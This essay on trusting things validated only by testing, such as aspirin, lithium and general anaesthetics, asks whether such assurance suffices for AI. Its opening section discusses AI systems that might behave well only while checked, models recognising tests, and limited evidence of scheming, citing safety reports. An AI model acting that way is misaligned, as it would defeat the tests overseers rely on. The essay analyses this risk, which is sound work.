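# Trusting what we do not understand: drugs, machines and AI systems judged by tests alone

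## The argument from drugs and what a clean test record proves

Black-box assurance is confidence in something based on its observed behaviour, without knowledge of how it produces that behaviour. Medicine relies on it heavily. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. In such cases people have good evidence of a drug's effect but do not know its mechanism, the internal chain of causes that produces the effect. Since at least 2017, writers on technology, medicine and regulation have asked whether such confidence is good enough for artificial intelligence (AI), because nobody can fully explain the most capable AI systems either.

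Developers train such a system rather than writing it line by line. They choose an architecture, a network of connected nodes loosely modelled on neurons, and a training procedure, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs score well on a very large number of examples. Even the people who built the finished network may be unable to understand it, and nobody can tell what it aims at by inspecting it. It may behave well because training gave it the aims its developers intended, or because good behaviour serves some other aim, at least while anyone is checking. Either kind of system would pass the same tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that as systems become more capable, "behavioural success alone becomes an increasingly weak signal of alignment", where alignment is the match between a system's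 aims and those its developers intended.

The evidence for this worry was inconclusive in early 2026. The same paper describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited, often anecdotal and hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records growing experimental evidence that models can tell a test from real use, but finds too little evidence to determine whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of human control.

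Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines two ways of finding a system's goals, watching its behaviour and probing its internal states, and concludes that neither measures them objectively. On this view, someone who attributes a goal to a system is only reporting how well a formal model fits it. That is a strong thesis, but a weaker one is enough to support the worry, which is that developers today have no reliable way to read a system's goals and must argue from indirect signs.

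Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes such an argument in its *Risk Report* (2026). The company thinks its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It bases this judgment on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the current models' training, and an assessment of their alignment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk is low, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, but they called the report "far from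 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

### London's argument from medicine

The best-developed reply to demands for explanation comes from the bioethicist Alex John London, in a 2019 paper in the Hastings Center Report. He was answering critics who held that doctors should not rely on diagnostic software whose conclusions cannot be explained. London grants that this old demand makes sense in some fields. Structural engineers can say why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes and can calculate loads and tolerances in advance. He argues that medicine lacks this kind of knowledge, and that holding its tools to the engineer's standard misjudges how much medicine knows.

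The argument starts from medicine, where treatments often work without anyone being able to explain why. London gives aspirin and lithium as examples, but the point also applies to doctors' judgement. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, so a doctor has to judge how age, sex or a second illness will change a treatment's effect. That judgement draws on associations built up over years, which the doctor often cannot explain to anyone else. If opacity is a reason to reject software, it is also a reason to reject much clinical judgement.

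London then points to the poor record of medical theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Trials similarly discredited high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for advanced breast cancer. In one large trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of preventing it. They had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

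Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials late in the process, fail there. Each of those late failures had a rationale and encouraging earlier results behind it. This is good evidence that a plausible mechanism is not enough. It is weaker evidence about the value of mechanistic evidence (evidence about the inner chain of causes, as opposed to outcomes), because theories also guide which compounds researchers test. A fair comparison would need the success rate of compounds picked without any theory, which these figures do not include.

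London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing should take priority over explanation. A rule that favours explainable software over more accurate software harms the patients whose illnesses the less accurate program misses.

The hardest case for this position comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues, who found that a neural network for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home would have put those patients in danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model that doctors could inspect and correct. London replies that the network was right about the question its data could answer, which was who dies given standard care,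 and that the error would lie in using it for a different question. The remedy is then to validate a system for one specific decision and use it only for that decision. This seems correct as far as it goes, but somebody first had to notice the asthma pattern to see that the two questions were different, and inspecting a model is one way to notice such patterns.

London's position therefore comes with conditions. Regulators should limit a system to tasks for which tests have established its accuracy. Developers should test it on several sets of data that reflect the variety of real settings, look for the conditions under which it fails, and compare it with current practice in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Someone should keep auditing it after release.

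All of this concerned software that helps doctors make diagnoses and predictions. London did not extend it to capable AI agents, which pursue tasks over many steps and act on other computer systems as they go. Whether the precedent transfers to them depends on conditions that only become clear from the cases themselves. Scherer (2017) had already made a broader version of the argument in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*. He pointed out that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, when nobody knew that viruses existed, and that doctors prescribe many psychiatric drugs whose workings are barely understood. Society accepts such drugs because it requires thorough testing before sale. Scherer wanted the same for any AI system that cannot show its reasoning, although he doubted that a regulator modelled on the US drug agency would be practical for AI, and he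 expected long and costly tests to favour the largest companies.

### The aspirin comparison at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a drug's mechanism to be known before approving it. Ouyang (2024), in *What to do about AI in health?*, reports that regulators, academics and industry experts at a conference in late 2023 discussed whether a safe and effective AI model would need a full explanation to win FDA approval. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, drew an analogy with drugs and their mechanisms of action, and *The Aspirin Test For AI?* (McCaughan, 2024) discussed the comparison the following April.

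Other officials used this argument too. *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem*, a report in the trade publication Pink Sheet on an FDA meeting about AI in drug development, quotes one who gave the example of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. Pharmacologists have established that these drugs block the reuptake of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, but the official said "We have no clue" how that relieves depression. She argued that understanding comes in degrees, for drugs and for models alike. A statistician from industry at the same meeting stressed that requiring an explanation would mean turning down tools that appear to work well.

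The officials had reservations about unexplained models. Hussein Ezzeldin, a digital health expert at the agency, said that a model nobody understands would be "a hard pill to swallow" if it were the only evidence, but that agreement between its output and data from other sources would count as a kind of validation. Views within the agency also differed. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI’s Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?*, its chief medical officer, Hilary Marston, saw a problem in black-box models because FDA reviewers like to redo the analyses in an application. The trade magazine MM+M reported that Califf himself saw a limit to the analogy, because a drug is still the same ten years later, while generative AI changes.

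FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance "for a particular COU", or context of use. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering one question. Companies establish this trust by collecting evidence. To use the model for something else, a company would have to make the case again, much as a drug maker must for a new disease.

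### Why random assignment shows cause without mechanism

London and the FDA both rely on the randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group and records what happens to each group. Califf explained why it matters at a 2024 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, after a congressman argued that vitamin D would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives from COVID-19. People with more vitamin D in their blood get many diseases less often, but they also tend to be healthier in other ways and to spend more time in the sun. When researchers gave the vitamin to one group and a placebo (a dummy pill) to an equal group, the difference disappeared for most diseases.

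Each patient has two possible outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it. The effect on that patient is Y₁ − Y₀, which nobody can observe because each patient either takes the treatment or does not. If patients or doctors choose, the people who take the treatment may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the outcome. Vitamin D levels, for example, are correlated with sun exposure and general health. Assigning the treatment by coin toss prevents such systematic differences, because the toss does not depend on age, wealth, genes or anything else about the patient, including things nobody has thought to measure. In a large enough trial, the treated group's average outcome is therefore close to the average of Y₁ for everyone in the trial, and the comparison group's is close to the average of Y₀, so the difference between them estimates the average effect. If that difference is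 larger than chance would plausibly produce, the treatment caused it.

Those lines don't mention how the treatment works, so they would apply equally to a herb, an operation or software that advises doctors. They also protect against treatments that have a persuasive mechanism but don't work. Califf told the same hearing that hydroxychloroquine, an older drug, had looked exciting against the COVID virus in the laboratory, but that randomised trials then found no benefit.

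A drug trial gives the average effect on the people who took part, at the dose they took, as measured by the outcomes researchers counted during the months of follow-up. A treatment that helps most patients and harms a few can still show a good average.

### What representative testing requires

Trial volunteers are rarely a random sample of future patients, and randomly assigning them to two groups makes the groups comparable only with each other. A test must also be representative, meaning that its conditions resemble actual use closely enough for the results to apply to the people who will use the product later.

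Suppose a drug injures 1% of people with kidney disease and nobody else, and that the trial excludes people with kidney disease. The trial will find no injuries from the drug, whether it enrols 3,000 patients or 300,000, because it includes nobody the drug can injure. If ten million people eventually take the drug and 5% of them have kidney disease, the drug will injure 5,000 people.

For software, the same requirement covers the inputs, the setting and the passage of time. Califf (2024), in *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf*, said that to know whether an algorithm improves health, a health system must keep testing it, since accuracy drifts "often in unpredictable, and sometimes dangerous ways". It must also follow up the patients on whom doctors use the algorithm, or at least a valid sample of them. Califf thought that American hospitals lacked the means to do this because they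 lose sight of most patients at discharge. That October, as Chief Healthcare Executive (2024) reported, he said that an AI system needs validation in the specific setting where it is released, and that he did not know of a single US health system able to do it. His agency was comfortable with unexplained models. He objected to the state of the testing, which the argument from drugs assumes is adequate.

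### The rule of three

Even a perfectly representative test is limited by its size. Suppose each use of a product has the same small probability p of causing some harm, independently of every other use. The probability that a single use causes no harm is 1 − p, so the probability that n uses in a row cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Now suppose that a test of n uses has found no harm at all. The record does not show that p is zero, because small values of p would often produce a clean record too. It does count against large values. By the usual convention, a value of p is implausible if it would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The border lies where

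(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if no failure appears in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were above that limit, fewer than one in twenty such sets of trials would be free of failures.

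If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of that harm is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The trial cannot exclude a harm at that rate, because there is about a 5% chance that it would affect none of the 3,000 patients. Among ten million users, it would affect 10,000. A rarer harm, affecting 1 user in 10,000, would have a 74% chance of not appearing in the trial and would injure 1,000 of the ten million.

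| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | People harmed at that rate among ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

These are upper limits. The true rate may be far lower or zero, but the test record alone cannot show this. Each tenfold gain in assurance requires ten times as many trials. Knowledge of a mechanism could in principle reduce that work, because someone with solid grounds for thinking a harm impossible does not need three million clean trials to believe that it is rare.

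The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and 3,000 runs of a program on nearly identical inputs are not 3,000 independent trials of what its users will do with it. It also assumes that testers can tell when the product has caused harm. Heart attacks happen to people who take no drug, so a trial in older patients is likely to record some even if the drug is harmless, and the investigators have to look for an excess over the comparison group. If 1% of untreated patients have a heart attack during the trial and the drug adds one more per 1,000, there would be about 30 heart attacks in a group of 3,000 without the drug and 33 in a group of the same size with it. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, but among ten million users the drug would cause 10,000 heart attacks.

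## Aspirin: used for seventy years before anyone knew how it worked

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, about half a century before the first modern randomised drug trials, so people came to trust it by using it. Its precursor, willow bark, was an old remedy for pain and fever, and in 1763 the English clergyman Edward Stone reported that it had helped fifty feverish patients. Nineteenth-century chemists learned to make a related compound, salicylic acid, which worked but caused nausea and ringing in the ears. On 10 August 1897 Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made a pure and stable variant by attaching a small group of atoms called an acetyl group. *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, a review of aspirin and similar drugs, recounts that Bayer's research director, Heinrich Dreser, then found in animal tests that the compound reduced fever, pain and inflammation, and brought it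 to market as a powder.

By 1904 annual production was nearly 26 tonnes, according to the history in *Acetylsalicylic Acid*, and during the First World War people began to buy aspirin without a prescription. Widespread use was a fair test of whether the drug worked for fever and headache, because a temperature falls within an hour or two and millions of people could repeat the test each time they fell ill. Companies even developed new drugs by looking at effects alone. *From NSAIDs to Glucocorticoids and Beyond* describes how aspirin's characteristic effects served as a model for phenylbutazone in the 1940s and indomethacin in the 1960s, when nobody could yet say what any of these drugs did inside the body.

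Everyday use is a much poorer guide to a drug's rare or preventive effects than to its relief of symptoms. A person whose headache lifts after taking aspirin will credit the tablet, but they can't tell whether it also prevented a heart attack.

### How aspirin works

Aspirin went unexplained for so long partly because the substances it acts on were barely known. In the 1930s researchers found that something in semen made the muscle of the womb contract and relax, and the Swedish physiologist Ulf von Euler named it prostaglandin. *The Role of Prostaglandins in Different Types of Cancer* relates that chemists learned only in the 1960s to make prostaglandins in large enough quantities for pharmacologists to study. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane published his work with ground-up guinea pig lung, which makes prostaglandins from a fatty acid called arachidonic acid. He showed that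 aspirin reduced the output, and that higher doses reduced it more. He shared a Nobel Prize in 1982 for this line of work.

Injured or inflamed cells release arachidonic acid from their membranes. An enzyme called cyclooxygenase (COX) converts it into an intermediate compound, which other enzymes turn into prostaglandins. Some prostaglandins make nerve endings more sensitive to pain and widen blood vessels, which produces redness and swelling. In the brain, they raise the temperature that the body tries to maintain. Aspirin enters the channel through which arachidonic acid reaches the working part of COX and leaves its acetyl group attached there. This blocks the channel, so prostaglandin production falls. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* describes how Philip Majerus and his collaborators used aspirin with a radioactive acetyl group in the mid-1970s to trace its action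 on proteins from human platelets, the cell fragments that clump together to plug a wound.

The acetyl group never comes off, so a cell that needs working COX has to make new COX. Platelets cannot do this, because they have no nucleus and so no genes for making the enzyme. They use COX to make thromboxane A2, which makes nearby platelets clump. Once aspirin reaches a platelet, that platelet makes almost no thromboxane for the rest of its roughly ten-day life. The body replaces roughly a tenth of its platelets each day, and a small daily dose is enough to disable the new ones.

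The cells lining the blood vessels use the same enzyme to make prostacyclin, which inhibits clotting, so a drug that shut down COX everywhere might do as much harm as good. But these cells have nuclei and can replace the enzyme within hours. Platelets are also exposed to aspirin in the veins from the gut to the liver, before the liver has broken much of it down, while the rest of the body receives a weaker dose. This is why 75 to 100 milligrams a day is enough to hinder clotting, although a headache dose is several times larger and its pain relief wears off in hours.

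### What the mechanism added

Doctors had known for decades that aspirin could make the stomach bleed, and Vane's discovery explained why. The stomach lining needs prostaglandins to maintain the mucus and blood supply that protect it from acid, and aspirin suppresses prostaglandins there too. Aspirin also stops platelets from making thromboxane, so they are slower to seal the damage. A coated tablet cannot remove the risk, because aspirin also reaches the stomach lining through the blood.

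Aspirin's new use, preventing clots, came only partly from understanding its mechanism. In the late 1960s, before Vane's paper, researchers had noticed that people bled for slightly longer after taking aspirin. Based on the tests available then, they classed it as a weak drug against platelets. Work in the 1970s showed that it almost completely blocks one of the routes by which platelets activate each other, and gave researchers reason to expect that small doses would be enough. That made aspirin a much more attractive candidate for treating heart attacks, which usually happen when a clot blocks an artery to the heart. But it did not show that patients would live longer, because platelets have other ways of activating each other and extra bleeding into the brain could have cancelled any benefit.

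ISIS-2, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival, settled the question in 1988. Doctors in 417 hospitals enrolled 17,187 patients within 24 hours of the first symptoms of a suspected heart attack. Each patient was randomly assigned to either streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, or a dummy infusion, and separately to either a month of daily aspirin (160 milligrams) or dummy tablets. The investigators counted deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over five weeks.

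| Treatment | Patients | Deaths within five weeks | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 4,300 | 568 | 13.2% |
| Aspirin only | 4,295 | 461 | 10.7% |
| Streptokinase only | 4,300 | 448 | 10.4% |
| Both drugs | 4,292 | 343 | 8.0% |

Of everyone assigned to aspirin, 9.4% died, compared with 11.8% of those given dummy tablets. That is about one death avoided for every forty people treated, with a drug that cost almost nothing and had been on sale for 89 years. Aspirin also halved the rate of further non-fatal heart attacks, from 2% to 1%, with no significant increase in brain haemorrhages or in bleeds that required a transfusion.

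### What eighty years of use had missed

In 1963 the Australian pathologist Douglas Reye and his colleagues described 21 children whose brains, livers and kidneys had failed. All had come to one hospital over 11 years, and 17 died. The condition, now called Reye's syndrome, typically begins as a child seems to be recovering from influenza or chickenpox. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions*, a review of drug harms in children, reports that a 1965 letter suggested a link with salicylates, the family of drugs that includes aspirin. The letter gave only one doctor's impression from one hospital, and the first controlled evidence came fifteen years later.

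Researchers in one American state compared seven children who had Reye's syndrome with 16 schoolmates who had been ill but had not developed it. All seven had taken salicylates, compared with eight of the 16. If the drug had nothing to do with the syndrome, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in forty. But the seven had also had fever more often, and parents give aspirin for fever, so aspirin use might only have been a sign of worse illness. Larger studies that matched children by their earlier illness made that explanation unlikely. In one by the US Public Health Service, published in 1987, 96% of the children with Reye's syndrome had taken salicylates, compared with 38% of the comparison group.

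Many countries' regulators advised against giving aspirin to children under 12, and from 1986 American labels had to carry a warning. British authorities later raised the age to 16, after four deaths among children between 12 and 16. The United States had recorded 555 cases of Reye's syndrome in 1980. *Potential alternatives in treatment of kawasaki disease*, a review of one of the few childhood illnesses for which doctors still use aspirin, reports 36 cases in 1987 and fewer than two a year since 1994. Some of the fall probably reflects better diagnosis, because doctors learned to recognise inherited disorders that look much like Reye's syndrome, but a drop of more than 90% in seven years is hard to attribute to that alone.

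Parents and doctors had little chance of spotting the link. The 555 cases came from about 64 million American children, which is a little under one child in 100,000 in a year, and most family doctors would never see one. At that rate, by the rule of three, a trial would need around 300,000 children to have a 95% chance of including even one case. The syndrome also followed an infection, which was the obvious thing to blame.

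By 1980 pharmacologists had understood aspirin's action on COX for nine years, but nobody had predicted from this that the drug could endanger a child with influenza. Nobody yet knows how it does so. Regulators acted on evidence about outcomes alone, as doctors had when they first adopted the drug.

### A result belongs to the people tested

ASPREE (Aspirin in Reducing Events in the Elderly) tested whether healthy older people would benefit from aspirin, as people with heart disease had in ISIS-2 and other trials. There was reason to expect that they would, because their platelets work in the same way and many of them will eventually have a heart attack or a stroke. The trial enrolled 19,114 people in Australia and the United States who were at least 70 years old, or 65 for members of American minorities, and had no history of cardiovascular disease, dementia or serious disability. Half took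 100 milligrams of aspirin a day and half took a placebo, for a median of 4.7 years.

*Effect of Aspirin on Cardiovascular Events and Bleeding in the Healthy Elderly* (McNeil, Wolfe and colleagues, 2018) reported 10.7 cases of cardiovascular disease per 1,000 people per year with aspirin and 11.3 with placebo, a difference well within the range of chance. Major bleeding was clearly more common with aspirin, at 8.6 per 1,000 people per year against 6.2. A companion paper, *Effect of Aspirin on Disability-free Survival in the Healthy Elderly* (McNeil, Woods and colleagues, 2018), found that aspirin did not prolong life free of dementia and disability. Slightly more people died in the aspirin group, 12.7 per 1,000 per year against 11.1.

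The trial does not rule out that aspirin helped these people's hearts. MDedge's *ASPREE* reported that, according to the investigators, the figures were compatible with a reduction in cardiovascular risk of up to 17%. But cutting 11.3 cases per 1,000 people per year by 17% would avoid only 1.9, fewer than the 2.4 extra major bleeds. The ISIS-2 patients were having suspected heart attacks, which aspirin helps to keep from getting worse, and more than one in ten of those on dummy tablets died within five weeks, so a small risk of bleeding was worth taking. Healthy volunteers took a similar kind of bleeding risk for years, with far less to gain. The investigators had expected about twice as many cardiovascular events as occurred, and at that rate the balance might have looked different.

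With longer follow-up, *Aspirin, cardiovascular events, and major bleeding in older adults* (2025) still found no cardiovascular benefit over the trial and the years after it combined, and 24% more major bleeding. In the later years alone, the former aspirin group had more heart attacks and strokes than the others. This finding is less certain because it covers only people who had no such event during the trial and agreed to continue, so the comparison no longer has the full protection of random assignment.

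The results for cancer also differ by age. Studies mainly of middle-aged people had suggested that aspirin reduces the risk of cancer after about ten years. *Cancer Incidence and Mortality With Aspirin in Older Adults* (2026) covers the ASPREE volunteers, who were followed for a median of 8.6 years. It found no difference in how many developed cancer, but 15% more cancer deaths in the aspirin group. The excess did not continue after the trial ended.

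A drug does not need to be judged separately in every subgroup. ISIS-2 showed this by dividing its patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra and strongly beneficial for everyone else. If 17,187 people are divided in enough ways, a good drug will seem to fail in some group by chance. Knowing how aspirin works gives a reason to expect its effect to depend on a fresh clot in a coronary artery and not on a birthday. But that knowledge was not enough to predict how large the difference between sick and healthy people would be, and measuring it took a second trial.

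### How many drugs still lack an explanation

Aspirin's main effects now have a good explanation, but those of lithium, the other drug in London's argument, still do not. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried lithium on manic patients in 1949, after noticing that it made guinea pigs placid. His theory, that mania came from a toxic substance in the body, was wrong, but the patients improved. Also in 1949, several Americans died after using lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt, and the United States did not approve lithium for mania until 1970.

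Blood tests did much to make lithium usable, because its helpful and poisonous concentrations are close together. Doctors typically aim for about 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre of blood, and signs of poisoning often appear above 1.5. Regular tests let them adjust the dose before harm occurs. They need to know which concentrations are safe, but they can learn this from patients' outcomes without knowing what lithium does in the brain. Researchers have found several enzymes that it inhibits, but are still unsure which of them matters for mood.

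Metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, lowers blood sugar largely by reducing the amount the liver releases, but *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* (Trapotsi, Hosseini-Gerami and Bender, 2021) describes its function as still unclear. One proposed mechanism involves AMPK, an enzyme that helps cells respond to low energy.

Estimates of how common such drugs are depend heavily on how thoroughly people have looked for their mechanisms. An often repeated figure is that 7% of approved drugs have no known target, the molecule a drug binds to in order to produce its benefit, and that up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism. In *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) checked how many approved drugs had no known target. They began with 1,382 approved drugs in a large database, which listed no target for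 127. They set aside those they could not sensibly match to a protein, such as drugs applied to the skin, which left 78. They used software to compare each drug's chemical structure with compounds whose targets were known, then searched the literature for confirmation. In most cases, they found a plausible published target that the database did not list. After they also consulted an updated version of the database, 13 drugs remained, about 1%. In a separate list of drugs approved anywhere in the world, the number without a known target fell from 352, a quarter of the total, to 44.

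A later count put the share of drugs without an assigned target higher, at about 5%. *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) assigned targets to 1,578 of 1,669 drugs. It included antibodies and other biological drugs, and left a drug unassigned when the literature was inconclusive. A fair estimate is therefore that 1% to 5% of drugs have no accepted target. Even an accepted target may be wrong. Reference works listed two families of receptors as the targets of benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, but it had no substantial effect on either when Gregori-Puigjané's team tested it in the laboratory.

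The share of drugs that are only partly understood must be larger, and nobody seems to have a good figure for it. A drug's target is only the first link in a chain that runs through signals inside cells and changes in tissues to how the patient feels. For many antidepressants, the first link is well established and the rest is disputed. Dronedarone, which American regulators approved in 2009 for irregular heartbeat, has too many candidate targets. Its label gives the mechanism as "unknown", although researchers have shown that it affects several of the channels and receptors that control the heart's rhythm. When Santos and colleagues compared the reference databases, one listed a single target for it, another three, and a third 18 proteins, each with a note that its role in the treatment was uncertain.

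## General anaesthesia: safe use of drugs that are still not fully explained

As with many antidepressants, pharmacologists know a good deal about which molecules general anaesthetics bind to, but much less about how this binding produces the drugs' effects. General anaesthetics make a patient unconscious, prevent memories from forming and, at a high enough dose, stop the body from moving in response to pain. These effects wear off as the drug leaves the body. According to *Windows to Consciousness*, more than 300 million people a year receive a general anaesthetic. An overdose can stop a patient's breathing and kill within minutes, but deaths caused by anaesthesia have become very rare.

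### How anaesthetics work

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston, and doctors elsewhere soon copied him. The first useful clue to how it worked came around 1900, when Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that an anaesthetic's potency rises with its solubility in fat. Anaesthetists now measure potency by the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. A potent drug has a low MAC. In these terms, Meyer and Overton's finding is that

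MAC × solubility in oil ≈ constant.

The minimum alveolar concentration (MAC) of halothane, an anaesthetic from the 1950s, is about 0.75%, and a litre of oil takes up about 224 litres of its vapour. For nitrous oxide, the MAC is about 104%, which is more than anyone can breathe at normal pressure, and a litre of oil takes up only 1.4 litres. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.7 for halothane and 1.5 for nitrous oxide, although halothane is nearly 140 times as potent.

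The obvious explanation, that anaesthetics dissolve in the fatty membranes of nerve cells and disturb them, led to wrong predictions. It would explain why substances as different as ether and xenon, which consists of single atoms, have similar effects. But it also implies that a slight fever should make people unconscious, because warming a membrane by about one degree disturbs it roughly as much as a surgical dose does. Alcohols with longer molecules should also keep working as anaesthetics, since they dissolve better in fat, but beyond a certain length they stop working.

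In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics inhibit a firefly enzyme that contains no fat, at roughly the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. The correlation between an anaesthetic's potency and its solubility in fat could therefore come from a greasy pocket in a protein as easily as from a membrane. Researchers turned to ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms into and out of nerve cells. Propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, strengthens the GABA-A receptor, a channel that quietens nerve cells. Ketamine blocks the NMDA receptor, a channel that excites them. Mice with one altered building block in their GABA-A receptors are much harder to anaesthetise with propofol, which is very direct evidence that the drug acts through this receptor. The inhaled drugs act on many channels at once, and *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, a 2025 review, reports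 that it is still unclear which of them matter most.

Much current research studies the drugs' downstream effects on the circuits that connect regions of the brain. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction*, also from 2025, describes how drugs with different targets all disrupt connections between the frontal and parietal regions, and particularly suppress signals running from front to back. Other work focuses on the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain and controls the flow of signals between sensory areas and the regions that interpret them. These findings fit two leading theories of consciousness. *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* explains that both theories imply people lose consciousness when the brain can no longer combine information across distant areas, even if each area stays active.

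Researchers do not yet know whether the weakened connections cause unconsciousness or merely accompany it. Ketamine is hard to explain with any single theory, because it leaves the sensory areas active and may let patients have vivid experiences while they do not respond. Researchers also have no sure way to tell whether a patient is unconscious. Kordas (2026) argues in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* that a patient who does not respond, and remembers nothing afterwards, may still have had some experience during the operation. Anaesthetists have seen hints of this by tightening a cuff around one arm before they inject a muscle relaxant, so that the hand can still move. Some patients who seem unconscious then squeeze a hand on request, and few of them remember it.

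### Counting the deaths

Anaesthesia was still dangerous a century after Morton. Beecher and Todd (1954), in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They attributed one death in every 1,560 patients to anaesthesia, and calculated that anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people as polio did in 1952.

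Recent figures are far lower. *Safety of anaesthesia* (2024), a report by the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists, counts 164 anaesthesia-related deaths in about 10.5 million Australian anaesthetics from 2018 to 2020, or one in 63,999. Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory could not supply data because of the pandemic. Taken at face value, this count and the earlier one imply that the risk has fallen about fortyfold in seventy years.

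Such comparisons are rough, because a death after surgery often has several causes and committees differ over which ones to count. The 164 Australian deaths include those to which anaesthesia only contributed, and reviewers blamed it entirely for 30, or about one in 350,000 anaesthetics. Patients' health makes an even larger difference. *Is Anesthesia Dangerous?* (Gottschalk, Van Aken and colleagues, 2011) reports a fall from 64 deaths per 100,000 in the 1940s to 0.4, but the later figure covers only patients without serious illness. In the French survey that figure comes from, the rate was 27 per 100,000 for people with a severe disease such as heart failure.

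Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, questioned a well-known claim by the US Institute of Medicine that the death rate from anaesthesia had fallen from 1 in 5,000 in the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. Only one published study had reported a rate that low, and it counted only deaths that occurred during the operation, in fairly healthy patients, and were caused solely by anaesthesia. In Lagasse's own data from two American hospital networks in the 1990s, errors by anaesthetists contributed to about one death per 13,000 anaesthetics. Lagasse concluded that the evidence did not establish the reported decline. Anaesthesia is almost certainly much safer than it was in 1950, but the size of the improvement since the 1980s is uncertain.

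### Was monitoring the cause?

Many anaesthetists credit the improvement to monitoring. In the 1980s Harvard's malpractice insurer asked whether major accidents were preventable, and a committee from the university's nine anaesthesia departments reviewed past claims. *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reports that the committee concluded more careful monitoring would prevent many of these accidents. Harvard adopted mandatory standards in 1985 and published them in 1986. An anaesthetist had to be present throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor the patient's breathing and circulation continuously. Alarms had to sound if the oxygen supply ran low or a mechanical ventilator came loose.

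The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national standards later in 1986. At first these encouraged but did not require pulse oximetry, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Pulse oximetry became a requirement in 1989, according to the APSF, an American anaesthesia safety foundation. None of these rules was based on a trial. Gravenstein (1986), in *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*, wrote that anaesthetists would "search in vain for scientific evidence" that one set of rules or another helped the average patient.

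Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, describe a review of more than a million anaesthetics given at Harvard's hospitals between 1976 and 1988, which identified 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia. Eight came from a failure to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen, which monitors should catch. Only one of the 11 happened after the standards took effect, which looked encouraging. But those years made up about a quarter of the period, so even if the accident rate had not changed, there was about a one in five chance of seeing no more than one accident in them.

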